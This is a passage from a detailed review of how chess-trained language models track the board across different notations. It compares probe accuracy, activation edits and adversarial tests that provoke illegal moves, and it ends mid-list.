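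| 16 layers | 99.8% | 99.6% | 12 | 74.7% |

On average, the probe gets about 0.6 squares per board wrong for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger, though the share of boards with no errors depends on how the errors cluster. Memorization is unlikely to explain the legal moves, because all 100 games Karvonen sampled had diverged from every training game by the tenth pair of moves.

The 16-layer model took twelve layers to track the board about as accurately as the 8-layer model did in six. Karvonen had expected a model to compute the board as early as possible and use its remaining layers to choose a move. Six layers are evidently enough to track ordinary games fairly well, so the task doesn't require twelve. Training rewards only the final prediction, so it doesn't push a model with spare layers to compute the board early.

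Karvonen left open how the models compute the board from the moves. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm that a GPT-2-style model trained on PGN might use to do this.

### Pieces still on their starting squares

Probes can read 75% of the squares correctly from the activations of an untrained network. These activations show roughly how far into the text a character is, so a probe can guess that most pieces are still on their starting squares early in the game and that many squares are empty later. A high score for a trained model could therefore come partly from pieces that have never moved.

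Karvonen and colleagues checked this by leaving out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of reported pieces that are really there) and recall R (the share of real pieces that the probe reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The linear probe's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. The score was 0.26 for a network with random weights. The trained model tracks pieces that have moved, and its high accuracy does not depend on easy squares.

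The same exclusion mattered much more for sparse autoencoders, the researchers' main subject. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set, and the researchers checked whether individual features corresponded to facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Using activations from the first layer, which contain very little information about the board, this method reached an F1 of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted, but only 0.01 when they were excluded.

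One of the features supports the idea that the model represents the board from the mover's side. The feature responded to a knight on e7 when White was to move and to a knight on e2 when Black was to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it represents an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank.

### Which pieces does the probe misplace?

If a SAN model tracks pieces by inferring which one moved, it should make the most errors on rooks and knights, fewer on bishops, and very few on kings. Karvonen reports the probe's F1 for each piece type at each model's best layer, this time including starting squares.

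| Piece | 8 layers, mine | 8 layers, yours | 16 layers, mine | 16 layers, yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Queen | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Rook | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Knight | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

The first column fits the prediction well, with rooks scoring lowest, knights next lowest, and kings highest. Rooks score below bishops in all four columns, and knights do in three. Probes on the untrained networks scored about 0.64 on rooks and only about 0.50 on knights, so the low rook scores aren't explained by rooks being harder to guess in general.

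The opposing king is an exception because it has the lowest score in the last column, even though SAN always shows which piece made a king move. Castling notation doesn't give the king's squares, but the same is true of the player's own king, which scored 0.997.

Even the rook result is only weak evidence about notation. Rooks tend to move later in the game, when positions are less familiar, and a UCI model might also do badly on them because it confuses them with queens. F1 scores do not distinguish these errors. To do that, researchers would need to count how often the probe finds an extra rook on a square that a rook has left, and how often it finds the wrong type of piece there.

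The table shows a clearer pattern by side than by type of piece. The probe located the mover's own pieces better than the opponent's in 11 of 12 comparisons. One possible reason is that the opponent has just moved, so the model has had less text in which to account for that move. Another is that writing a legal move depends more directly on the player's own pieces. The published scores aren't enough to choose between these explanations.

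Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether linear probes could recover more general facts about the position from the sixth layer of the 8-layer model. A SAN writer needs several of these facts.

| Fact about the position | F1, trained | F1, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Two pieces of one type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 |
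| One of the player's pieces is pinned to the king | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The perfect score for check is less impressive than it looks, because the plus sign on the previous move already shows that the player is in check. SAN doesn't mark pins directly. The low score for pins would make sense if the model sometimes fails to account for a pinned knight being unable to move, and so loses track of which knight moved.

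But a model may contain information that a linear probe recovers poorly, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. The model might represent each possible pin separately, in a way that a single weighted sum can't combine into "there is a pin somewhere". It might also compute whether a second knight could reach the same square only after it outputs N, in which case a probe at the full stop would be too early to detect the result.

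Karvonen has published the models and the probe code, so researchers could test the pinned-knight prediction, that tracking is less accurate after Ne2 than after Nge2, without training a new language model.

### Removing a piece from the model's board

To test whether the model uses its internal board to choose moves, Karvonen edited the activations in 5,000 positions:

1. Find a piece that the model intends to move, such as White's pawn on c2.
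2. Remove that pawn from a copy of the board. This altered board is used only for checking the answers.
3. Leave the text unchanged, but subtract the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the model's activations.
4. Sample five moves from the edited model and check whether they are legal on the altered board.

The edit is x′ = x − αp, where x is the list of activations, p is the list of 512 weights that the c2 probe uses for "my pawn", and α sets the strength of the edit.

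| Model | Legal on original board | Legal on altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unedited models did badly on the altered board mainly because they kept producing moves for the missing piece. More than 90% of the edited models' moves on that board were legal.

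The edited model evidently treated some of the edited squares as empty when it chose where other pieces could go. If the edit had only discouraged it from moving the pawn on c2, nearly all of its moves would still have been legal on the original board, but the legal share for the 16-layer model fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. Since 92.0% were legal on the altered board, at least 6.6% were legal only there. An example is moving a queen from d3 to c2, which is impossible while the pawn is on c2.

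Removing the c2 pawn also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct. Karvonen tried different edit strengths for each position and found one that gave legal moves about 98% of the time. This figure is an upper bound because it comes from searching for a strength that worked.

The result also depended on which layer Karvonen edited. When only one layer of the 8-layer model was edited, the share of moves that were legal on the altered board was 7.7% for the first layer, 85.5% for the fifth and 42.5% for the last. Editing the first layer was much worse than making no edit. The best layer for changing the board came slightly before the best one for reading it. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) reports a similar order in a model trained on UCI, where such edits succeeded 88% of the time.

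### Player skill and strange positions

Karvonen's models also learned to represent the players' skill, which is not part of the board state. A linear probe on the 16-layer model could tell players with an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Representing skill helps the model predict the text because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

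The model's estimate of player skill also complicates tests on unusual positions. Against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, the 16-layer model scored 69.6% from the normal starting position, with draws counting as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, it scored only 16.7%. At least part of the drop seems to come from the model predicting the moves of weak players, rather than from losing track of the board. Its training would encourage such predictions after an opening that no good player would choose. Karvonen found that adding a direction associated with skilled play to the model's activations raised the score to 43.2%, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill.

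Bad moves in strange positions are therefore poor evidence that a model is tracking the board badly. Illegal moves are better evidence, since even weak players make only legal moves in recorded games.

### From single moves to whole games

If a model makes 40 moves in a game and each is legal 99.8% of the time, it has about a 92% chance of completing the game without an illegal move. At 99.6%, the chance is about 85%.

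*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) further trained ten copies of Karvonen's 50-million-parameter model, each on a different grandmaster's games, keeping its 32-character vocabulary. Each model then played Stockfish's weakest level and forfeited the game if it made an illegal move. Depending on the model, about 78% to 87% of games finished without an illegal move. Assuming 40 moves per game, that corresponds to a legal-move rate of about 99.4% to 99.7%, close to Karvonen's figures.

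The remaining errors substantially lowered the models' scores. When Frisoni and colleagues prevented illegal moves, the average score of the five strongest models rose from 64.1% to 77.1%.

A more recent model had a higher error rate. *chessLLM* (2026), a model card by the GitHub user amanmprojects, describes a 15-layer model with 94.4 million parameters, trained on Lichess games with a single laptop graphics card. The model reads SAN without move numbers, one character at a time, after a tag that gives the players' approximate rating. The results come from one person and have had no outside review.

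Playing against itself, the model made 11,216 moves, of which 99.22% were legal. Of the 87 illegal moves, 80 were well-formed SAN. The model had almost completely learned how to write moves, and most of its errors were correctly written moves that the position didn't allow.

The most common error was naming a square that the piece could not reach. The model may have still been tracking a knight or rook on a square the piece had left, as the analysis of SAN predicts, or it may have missed a piece blocking the path. The card does not distinguish between these causes.

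Against Stockfish, the model forfeited 24 of 60 games with an illegal move. The card attributes this to Stockfish quickly leading the game into unfamiliar positions, where the model tracks the board less well. That may be right, but the contrast with self-play is smaller than it appears. At its self-play legal-move rate of 99.22%, the model would forfeit about 27% of games if it made 40 moves in each. A drop to about 98.7% would be enough to produce the observed 40%, and with only 60 games, that figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

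The probe classified 85.6% of squares correctly, compared with 64.5% for always giving the most common answer. That leaves about nine wrong squares per board. A model with that many pieces missing or misplaced would probably make far more illegal moves than this one did, which is a reason to doubt the card's explanation that the model's internal board is incomplete.

The probe may have missed information the model had. The card specifies that the probe was linear, used layer 10, and was trained and tested on separate games. It doesn't specify whether the probe labelled pieces as "mine" and "yours" or at which characters it read the board. Karvonen's results suggest that the probe would have underestimated the model's tracking if it used White and Black labels across both players' turns, or read the board in the middle of moves.

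## How reliable is tracking in larger models trained on square-to-square notation?

Toshniwal and colleagues trained on at most 200,000 games. Two studies from 2026 also use UCI but train on up to 16 million games, and in both, the models score nearly perfectly on ordinary games but fail on many unusual ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, play against their models with moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Walker and Lyons train their models to output the full game state and test them on random games. Neither study trains a model on another notation, so the results show how well UCI models can track the board, but not whether piece letters or SAN would have helped.

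### Playing for an illegal reply

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Each is a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters that reads one token per square, as in the 2021 experiments. Three of the sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The other three contain 500,000 games from Millionbase, 8 million games in which Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million games from Lichess. The Lichess set has about 1.1 billion moves, roughly 76 times as many as the largest set used in 2021.

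The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the model to predict all the legal options instead of the one a player chose. Before a move, the target spreads probability evenly over the squares of all pieces that can move. After the starting square, it spreads probability evenly over that piece's legal destinations. The other two objectives each add a linear probe for the board to one of the first two and train it together with the model, so the probe's errors also update the model.

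Balogh and Jelasity call a model "sound" if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal game. Nobody can check every game, but one counterexample is enough to show that a model isn't sound. To find one, a program plays White against the model, which always replies with its most probable token. For each legal White move m, the program looks up the probabilities of the model's replies r. It then plays

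m* = argmax over legal m of ( max over illegal r of P(r | game, m) ).

Suppose a game begins e2e4 d7d6. If White plays f1b5, the bishop gives check, and Black has only five legal replies. UCI doesn't mark the check. If the model still gives a high probability to an ordinary developing move such as g8f6, which is now illegal, f1b5 is a promising attack on the model.

White's moves are always legal. The attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that isn't over. Balogh and Jelasity attacked each model 1,000 times, starting each attack after ten moves from a training game. The table gives percentages for the six models trained by ordinary next-token prediction. "Occupied squares" leaves out squares that the probe correctly classifies as empty. The last column comes from a variant of the attack that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead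 of using only the highest.

| Training games | Legal moves, test games | Squares correct, probe | Occupied squares correct, probe | Failures against random moves | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3 | 84.2 | 60.1 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1 | 91.8 | 78.6 | 85.4 | 99.9 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.9 | 95.5 | 88.1 | 67.3 | 99.4 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.4 | 90.1 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 100.0 |
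| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.8 | 96.4 | 88.6 | 14.9 | 64.4 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.9 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 10.7 | 48.1 |

None of the 24 models is sound. The gap between the legal-move rate and the attack results is largest for the model trained on 10 million random games. Under the original attack, its games lasted about 51 moves after the opening, 26 of them by the model. At its ordinary rate of 99.86% legal moves, the model would make an illegal move in about 4% of such games, but the attack succeeded in 97.2%.

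### What counts as a failure

The 97.2% figure overstates the tracking problem because it includes false endings. In Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown, the model made an illegal move in 44.5% of the games and wrongly predicted the end in 50.2%, with a few percent in neither group. A model could track every piece correctly and still end a game too soon, for example by miscounting repeated positions. Still, 44.5% is about twelve times the rate of illegal moves expected from ordinary games.

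Counting only illegal moves also makes the benefit of more data clearer. Under the original attack, the share of games with an illegal reply fell from 84.2% with 500,000 random training games to 69.5% with 2 million and 44.5% with 10 million, while the attack's total success rate hardly changed.

A model trained on human games may be tracking the board well even when it produces a false ending, because it may be predicting a resignation in a hopeless position. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules end them, mostly because a player resigns. In one baseline, White always played the Lichess model's most probable move. The model failed in 28.7% of those games, with false endings accounting for 21.2 percentage points and illegal moves for 3.0. Balogh and Jelasity count a false ending as a broken rule, and suggest that this model partly overfitted to games that end early.

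Game length complicates the results for models trained on all the legal options. On Lichess games, this objective raised the legal-move rate from 99.85% to 99.98%, but the failure rate against random moves rose from 10.7% to 91.4%. This is probably because no training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models became extremely unreliable beyond that point. A model trained to rate all legal moves equally does not favor those that end the game quickly, so its games against the random player averaged about 142 moves, including the opening, and many reached 150. The ordinary Lichess model's games averaged about 60, probably because it played well enough to checkmate a random opponent.

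Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse after 150 moves as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board that is independent of sequence length. The collapse could also have a simpler cause, because GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and training never adjusted those for positions that no training game reached. They repeated the experiment with 24 models of the LLaMA design, which encodes position differently. Some of these could make legal moves beyond move 150, although they still showed a strong bias towards that length. The LLaMA models were no sounder overall, and the original attack succeeded in 97.9% of games against the one trained on 10 million random games and 65.9% against the Lichess one.

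### Starting from strange positions

The Lichess model was among the hardest to attack, but this was partly because its games stayed close to familiar ones. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced the opening from a training game with random legal moves, it failed much more often:

| Opening | Failures against random moves | Failures under the original attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | About 39% |
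| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

Some of the increase may again come from predicted resignations, since random play often leaves one side far behind and the average Lichess game in this set ends after 70 moves. Resignations are unlikely to explain all of the increase, however. A model that had learned to update the board correctly from any UCI move would be as accurate after bad moves as after good ones.

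The attacks also give a rough idea of what goes wrong. In every model, the most common errors include choosing a piece that cannot move and a mixed category that covers jumping over pieces and illegal castling. Moving a piece in the wrong direction, such as a rook along a diagonal, is a separate category. Piece letters should prevent this error more directly than any other, but it isn't consistently among the most common.

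Even so, the larger models may not always know which piece is where. If a model mistakes a hemmed-in bishop for a knight and tries to jump out with it, the error counts as choosing a piece that cannot move. Balogh and Jelasity note that only two of their categories, moving from an empty square and moving the opponent's piece, clearly result from tracking the board incorrectly. The others can also come from not knowing the rules. Running the same attacks on a UCI + AP model would show how many of the remaining errors come from mistaking the type of piece.

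### Does the model use the board that the probe finds?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the models, the boards their probes extract play no causal role in predicting the next token. They tested this in several ways, and the evidence is mixed.

The first test was another attack, in which White played the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the model relied on the board the probe read, it should have started making illegal moves. The attack made the probe much less accurate, but it caused illegal moves in fewer games than random moves did. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, for example, it succeeded in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for random moves.

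These totals include false endings, however, and the random games lasted more than twice as long. Counting only illegal moves reverses the result. The attack on the probe produced them in 13.4% of games, compared with 9.3% for random play. The attack also had the higher rate for 11 of the 12 models trained on random games, though in one case the difference was negligible. An attack that played the move the model rated least likely produced illegal moves in 25.6% of games. So probe errors do go along with illegal moves, but perhaps only because strange positions cause both.

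The second test was the joint training, which raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% of squares to nearly 100% for the model trained on 10 million random games. The legal-move rate barely changed, going from 99.86% to 99.85%. This is better evidence, because if the model had been choosing moves from an imperfect record of the board, a nearly perfect one should have helped.

Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that joint training made the Lichess model sounder in unusual positions, although they describe its effect on soundness as negligible. With joint training, the model's failure rate after 60 random moves fell from 49.5% to 34.3% against a random opponent and from 86.4% to 79.7% under the original attack. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so the first difference is too large to be sampling noise, although it could reflect variation between two training runs. Like UCI + RAP, joint training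 gives the model extra information about the pieces during training, but the model reads plain UCI in the test. In both cases, the extra information may help most where ordinary patterns of play are of little use to the model.

The third test compares two gradients. For a given position, let x be the model's final-layer activations, L₁ the error in predicting the next token, and L₂ the error in reading the board. The gradient of each error with respect to x shows which small change to the activations would affect it most. If both predictions depended on the same information, the gradients should often point in similar directions. Balogh and Jelasity measured

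cosine distance = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖),

which is 0 for gradients that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. The average was between 0.966 and 1.000 for all 24 models, so a small change that improved the probe's reading would do almost nothing for the next token. For the jointly trained probes, this may be less informative, because a probe that makes almost no errors has very little error left to reduce.

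Finally, the researchers looked at the illegal moves that models made under the attack on the probe. If a model moved illegally because it was tracking the wrong board, and the probe had found that board, the move should be legal on it. Only 19.3% of the ordinary Lichess model's illegal moves were legal on the probe's board, compared with 38.6% for the ordinary model trained on 500,000 random games and more than half for two of the Millionbase models. The probe's mistakes therefore matched the model's own most closely in the models trained on the least data.

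All of these tests use the final layer, after most of the model's computation is done. A model could build a board in its middle layers, use it to choose a move, and retain little of it by the final layer. That would fit the piece-deletion test on PGN models, where edits worked well in a middle layer but hardly at all in the last. Edits have also worked in a model trained on UCI, so the notation doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. The probes also read the board only at the end of a move, when the model is about to choose the starting square of the next one. The gradient test doesn't cover the model's choice of ending square, which comes one token later.

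The results are good evidence that a final-layer probe can be accurate without showing what determines a model's moves. They don't rule out an internal representation of the board that the probe decodes poorly or from too late a layer.

### Training a model on the board itself

Walker and Lyons avoid most of these difficulties because their models output the game state instead of choosing moves. They train the models on all 75 labels after every move, so they don't need to fit a probe afterwards or infer the board from the models' behaviour.

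The main measure is exact-state accuracy, the share of positions in which all 75 labels are right. It is stricter than exact-board accuracy because an error in one of the two FEN move counters, for example, makes the whole state wrong. It is also much stricter than average label accuracy. On human games, the smallest transformer got 95.8% of the labels right, but it got all 75 right in only 26.7% of positions.

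Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. The recurrent models update their stored state h, a list of numbers, after each move xₜ roughly as follows:

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ).

How well this can work depends on the matrix A. If A is diagonal, it can only rescale each number separately. In SLiCE, A consists of 8-by-8 blocks, so a move can also mix or swap numbers within a block, which should help in tracking pieces from square to square. The theoretical results on S₅ partly motivated these designs.

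All the models were trained on the same 10 million Lichess games. The smallest have one layer and about 3 million parameters, and the largest have six layers and between 35 and 43 million parameters. The table gives their exact-state accuracy, in percent, on 10,000 human games from the following month.

| Design | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.69 | 74.44 | 99.86 | 99.96 |
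| SLiCE | 41.23 | 96.57 | 99.85 | 99.95 |
| Mamba-3 | 51.97 | 98.13 | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.47 | 99.12 | 99.93 | 99.96 |

The recurrent designs have a large advantage in small models, but by four layers the differences on human games have almost disappeared. Small transformers may do so badly because one or two layers give them few chances to follow a piece back through its earlier moves. However, the larger models are also wider, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

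About 17% of the test positions followed a sequence of moves that also occurred in training. With those positions excluded, the six-layer models still got between 99.93% and 99.98% of the states right, so memorized openings don't explain the high scores. UCI therefore gives a fairly small model enough information to reconstruct nearly every position in ordinary human games, including the types of pieces that the text never names. These models had the true board as a training target, so their scores don't show that next-move prediction would teach a model to track as well.

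### The same rules in random games

Random games reach positions that rarely occur in human games. But all 1,968 possible move tokens occur in both the training set and the random games, so unfamiliar tokens don't explain the models' failures.

The original random games are also much longer than human ones, so Walker and Lyons made a second set by cutting them to the lengths of the human test games. The table shows exact-state accuracy for the six-layer models on all three sets. The last two columns show how often the models got all 64 squares right in the full random games, and how often they got both counters right.

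| Design | Human games | Random, human lengths | Random, full length | Board only, full length | Counters only, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 | 81.25 | 84.85 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 | 84.97 | 84.77 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 | 92.08 | 86.99 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 | 87.44 | 65.92 |

On random games of human length, the transformer got 2.62% of states wrong, up from 0.04% on human games. It tracked only 76.6% of these random games without a single error, compared with 99.6% of the human games. For Mamba-3, that share fell from 99.8% to 89.4%. On full-length random games, Mamba-3 tracked 10.8% without error, and no other model exceeded 6%.

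Much of the decline at full length is unrelated to piece positions. Gated DeltaNet has the lowest exact-state accuracy but is second-best at tracking the board itself. Its exact-state accuracy fell from 86.8% between moves 160 and 180 to 13.2% between moves 240 and 260. Few human games last that long, so its training data probably included few such high move numbers. A UCI model has to count moves, whereas a PGN model could copy the move number from the text. By move 500, every model's exact-state accuracy was zero, although each still got more than 93% of its labels right.

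The less expressive versions of the recurrent designs usually did worse. On the random games of human length, replacing the blocks in SLiCE with a diagonal matrix lowered its score by 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on model size, and Mamba-3 beat Mamba-2 by 3 to 13 points. Gated DeltaNet did better when it could reverse the sign of stored values, except at the largest size, where the simpler version was slightly better. Some of these pairs also differ in their number of parameters, and the reported margins of error cover the choice of test games but not the variation between training runs.

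Walker and Lyons report board errors as a single total, so it's unclear how many come from losing track of a piece's type. Adding piece letters to UCI should remove many of the errors if the models mostly put the wrong piece on the right square, but it would help much less if they mostly leave captured pawns on the board after en passant or misplace rooks after castling. The drop at human lengths is more useful to explain because those games have the same number of moves as the human ones. Their pieces don't necessarily have longer histories to trace, so the difficulty may lie in the unfamiliar positions.

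## Can results obtained under different notations be compared?

The published results can't be compared fairly. Karvonen's larger PGN model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, while the UCI model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on 200,000 games scored 97.7%. But the PGN model had about 80 times as many training games, and the two percentages come from different tests. Probe scores are just as hard to compare. Balogh and Jelasity trained the closest match to Karvonen's models, using nearly the same games in UCI, but too much else differs to tell what effect the notation had.

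### Different tests of legality

Karvonen's models write a whole move, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues supply the starting square of the piece the player actually moved, and the model only has to complete the move. The model therefore can't fail by choosing an empty square, an opposing piece or a piece with no legal moves. Choosing a piece with no legal moves was among the most common errors in Balogh and Jelasity's attacks.

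In other respects, the UCI test is harder. Its positions come 51 to 100 moves into a game, when the model has a long history to track. It also leaves out pawns, and 56% of the "played" prompts involve a rook or a queen, whose paths other pieces can easily block. If a model made no mistakes in the first 50 moves of a 75-move game and was right 97.7% of the time after that, it would score 99.2% overall, which would close most of the gap with the PGN model.

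Scores can be hard to compare even when the notation is the same. Balogh and Jelasity trained a UCI model with the same design and tokenization as Toshniwal and colleagues' model, using 500,000 games from the same collection, Millionbase. When it had to write moves in full, 96.4% were legal, compared with 97.7% for Toshniwal and colleagues' model, which was trained on fewer games.

The harder task may be only part of the reason, because this model also seems weaker. Its perplexity was 3.13 per token, which at about 2.03 tokens per move gives a perplexity per move of about 3.13^2.03, or 10.1. The 2021 model reached 7.7 on other games from the same collection. Balogh and Jelasity's settings imply only about 2,900 training updates, compared with up to 33,000 in 2021.

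Results also depend on how a model picks its move. When Balogh and Jelasity sampled from their Lichess model's four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one, the model's failure rate against random moves rose from 10.7% to 24.6%.

Karvonen's 8-layer model made 99.6% legal moves in the main evaluation and 99.8% as the unedited baseline in the piece-deletion test. Its error rate was therefore 0.4% in one test and 0.2% in the other, a difference as large as the one between the 8-layer and 16-layer models in the main evaluation. Karvonen and colleagues later cite the 99.8% figure for this model.

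### When is a SAN move wrong?

In SAN, a model can fail by misspelling a legal move or get credit for a move that would be illegal in UCI. The first two rows of this table use the pinned-knight opening, in which White has knights on c3 and g1 and only the one on g1 can legally move to e2.

| What the model does | UCI | SAN, strict parser | SAN, lenient parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to move the pinned knight, having lost track of the other one | c3e2, illegal | Ne2, accepted | Ne2, accepted |
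| Moves the g1 knight but misses the pin | g1e2, legal | Nge2, rejected | Nge2, accepted |
| Moves a knight from b1 to d2, forgetting that the f3 knight could go there too | b1d2, legal | Nd2, rejected | Nd2, accepted if any knight will do |
| Gives check with a queen on e3 but omits the plus sign | d4e3, legal | Qe3, rejected | Qe3, accepted |

In the first row, the SAN model has made two tracking errors, but its move doesn't reveal them. In the last row, the SAN model may have tracked every piece correctly. UCI models can also produce malformed text, such as e8q, which has no starting square, but UCI has far fewer spelling rules to break.

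A lenient parser is reasonable for measuring board-state tracking, since FIDE lets players omit the marks for captures and checks, but a strict parser is better for measuring whether a model has learned SAN. Karvonen doesn't specify which spellings of a move counted as legal.

Small differences in parser leniency matter when scores are this high. If about 5% of a SAN model's moves gave check and the model omitted the plus sign from one in 50 of those, a strict parser would reject an extra 0.1% of its moves. That would lower a score of 99.8% to 99.7% and raise the error rate by half.

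Some parsers accept more than one notation. *ChessArena* (2025), a competition for general-purpose language models, prompts models for UCI moves, but its parser accepts a SAN move if it can't find a UCI one. This helps keep a game going, but the resulting legal-move rate can include moves in both notations, so it doesn't measure performance under either one alone.

### From correct squares to correct boards

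Per-square accuracy makes large differences between probes look small. A probe with 99.6% accuracy gets an average of 0.26 of the 64 squares wrong per board. If the errors were independent, it would get every square right on 77% of boards (0.996⁶⁴), compared with 56% for a probe with 99.1% accuracy.

Errors probably aren't independent, because placing a piece on the wrong square usually makes two squares wrong. If all errors came in pairs, the share of perfect boards would be roughly a³², where a is the per-square accuracy. The lowest possible share is 1 − 64(1 − a), which would happen if every imperfect board had exactly one wrong square.

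| Squares correct | Wrong squares per board | Perfect boards, independent errors | Perfect boards, paired errors | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% (PGN, 16 layers) | 0.26 | 77% | 88% | 74% |
| 99.1% (PGN, 8 layers) | 0.58 | 56% | 75% | 42% |
| 97.0% (UCI, Lichess) | 1.9 | 14% | 38% | 0% |

The true shares could be higher still if the errors are concentrated in a few difficult games. If errors were independent, Walker and Lyons' smallest transformer would give a perfect state only about 4% of the time at its average label accuracy, but the actual figure was 26.7%. Researchers therefore need to measure exact-board accuracy directly, and they could do so from the probe outputs they already have.

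### What the probes measure

The UCI probe's lower score doesn't necessarily mean the UCI model tracks the board less accurately, because the researchers also used the probes differently.

One difference between the studies is how they score their probes. Balogh and Jelasity report 91.8% accuracy for their Lichess model, which uses UCI, when they leave out squares that the probe correctly classifies as empty. Karvonen and colleagues also leave out empty squares but report an F1 score, 0.98 for the 8-layer PGN model. If A is Balogh and Jelasity's accuracy, F1 equals A when every error is the wrong piece on an occupied square, and 2A/(1 + A) when every error is a missing or extra piece. An accuracy of 91.8% corresponds to an F1 between about 0.92 and 0.96. This is still below 0.98, so scoring doesn't explain the whole difference.

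The probes' labels might explain some of the remaining difference. Balogh and Jelasity's probes label pieces as White or Black, which earlier work on Othello found harder for probes to learn than "mine" and "yours". Probes trained on the same UCI activations might therefore score higher with "mine" and "yours" labels.

The probes also read different layers. Karvonen reports results from each model's best layer, which was never the last one, while Balogh and Jelasity probe only the last layer.

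The probes also read the board at different points. The PGN probe reads the activations at the full stop, which appears only before White's moves. In `Nc6 3.`, the model processes a space, a digit and the full stop after Black's move, so it has three extra tokens in which to update its board. The UCI probe reads the activations at the token that completes each move, whether White's or Black's.

Comparing probe scores also requires a baseline. Karvonen's probes classified about 75% of squares correctly on untrained networks, so the trained 8-layer model closed about 96% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Balogh and Jelasity don't report a comparable baseline for their UCI models. They found that their probes get worse at identifying pieces as a game goes on, while overall accuracy stays high because more squares are empty. A test set with longer games could therefore affect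 the two measures differently.

When Balogh and Jelasity trained the final-layer probe together with the Lichess model, the probe's accuracy rounded to 100.00%, so UCI itself doesn't limit it to 97.0%.

### The closest match

Balogh and Jelasity took their Lichess games from Karvonen's data set and removed those longer than 150 moves. The models in the two studies therefore trained on nearly the same games in different notations. This table compares Karvonen's two models with the UCI model that Balogh and Jelasity trained by ordinary next-token prediction.

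| | PGN, 8 layers | PGN, 16 layers | UCI, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 50 million | 86 million |
| Tokens per move | About 5.7 | About 5.7 | About 2.0 |
| Passes through the games | About 9 | About 9 | 3 |
| Tokens processed in training | 61 billion | 61 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Updates to the model | 600,000 | 600,000 | About 95,000 |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.85% |
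| Squares correct | 99.1% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| Probe layer | 6, the best | 12, the best | 12, the last |
| Probe labels | Mine and yours | Mine and yours | White and Black |
| Probe reads at | Full stop before White's move | Full stop before White's move | End of every move |
| Games used to fit the probe | 10,000 unseen, five passes | 10,000 unseen, five passes | 50,000 from training, one pass |

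The UCI model has the highest legal-move rate but the lowest probe score. Neither result is a convincing argument for UCI or PGN.

The legal-move result is slightly more suggestive. The UCI model made about a quarter fewer illegal moves than the 16-layer PGN model, despite seeing each game only a third as often. It also used about a fifth as much computation, estimated roughly as parameters times training tokens. This is consistent with legal moves being easier to learn from UCI. But the UCI model also has more parameters, and the 0.05 percentage point gap in illegal-move rates could easily come from the choice of test positions, the method of picking moves or the parser.

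### Does notation explain the conflicting results on edits?

When Karvonen deleted a piece from the PGN models' activations, the models usually moved as though the piece was gone. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board states their probes decoded had no causal role in most of their UCI models. The difference in notation could explain this disagreement.

A SAN model needs more information about the position to write its next move, because it must predict the notation's extra letters and marks correctly. At the end of a UCI move, the model only has to predict the next starting square, and it can wait until the following token to compute where that piece may go. Training on SAN might therefore lead a model to represent more of the board at the point where the probe reads it.

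But edits have also worked in a model trained on UCI, so SAN isn't necessary for a model to use a board that probes can find. There are several other possible explanations for the conflict:

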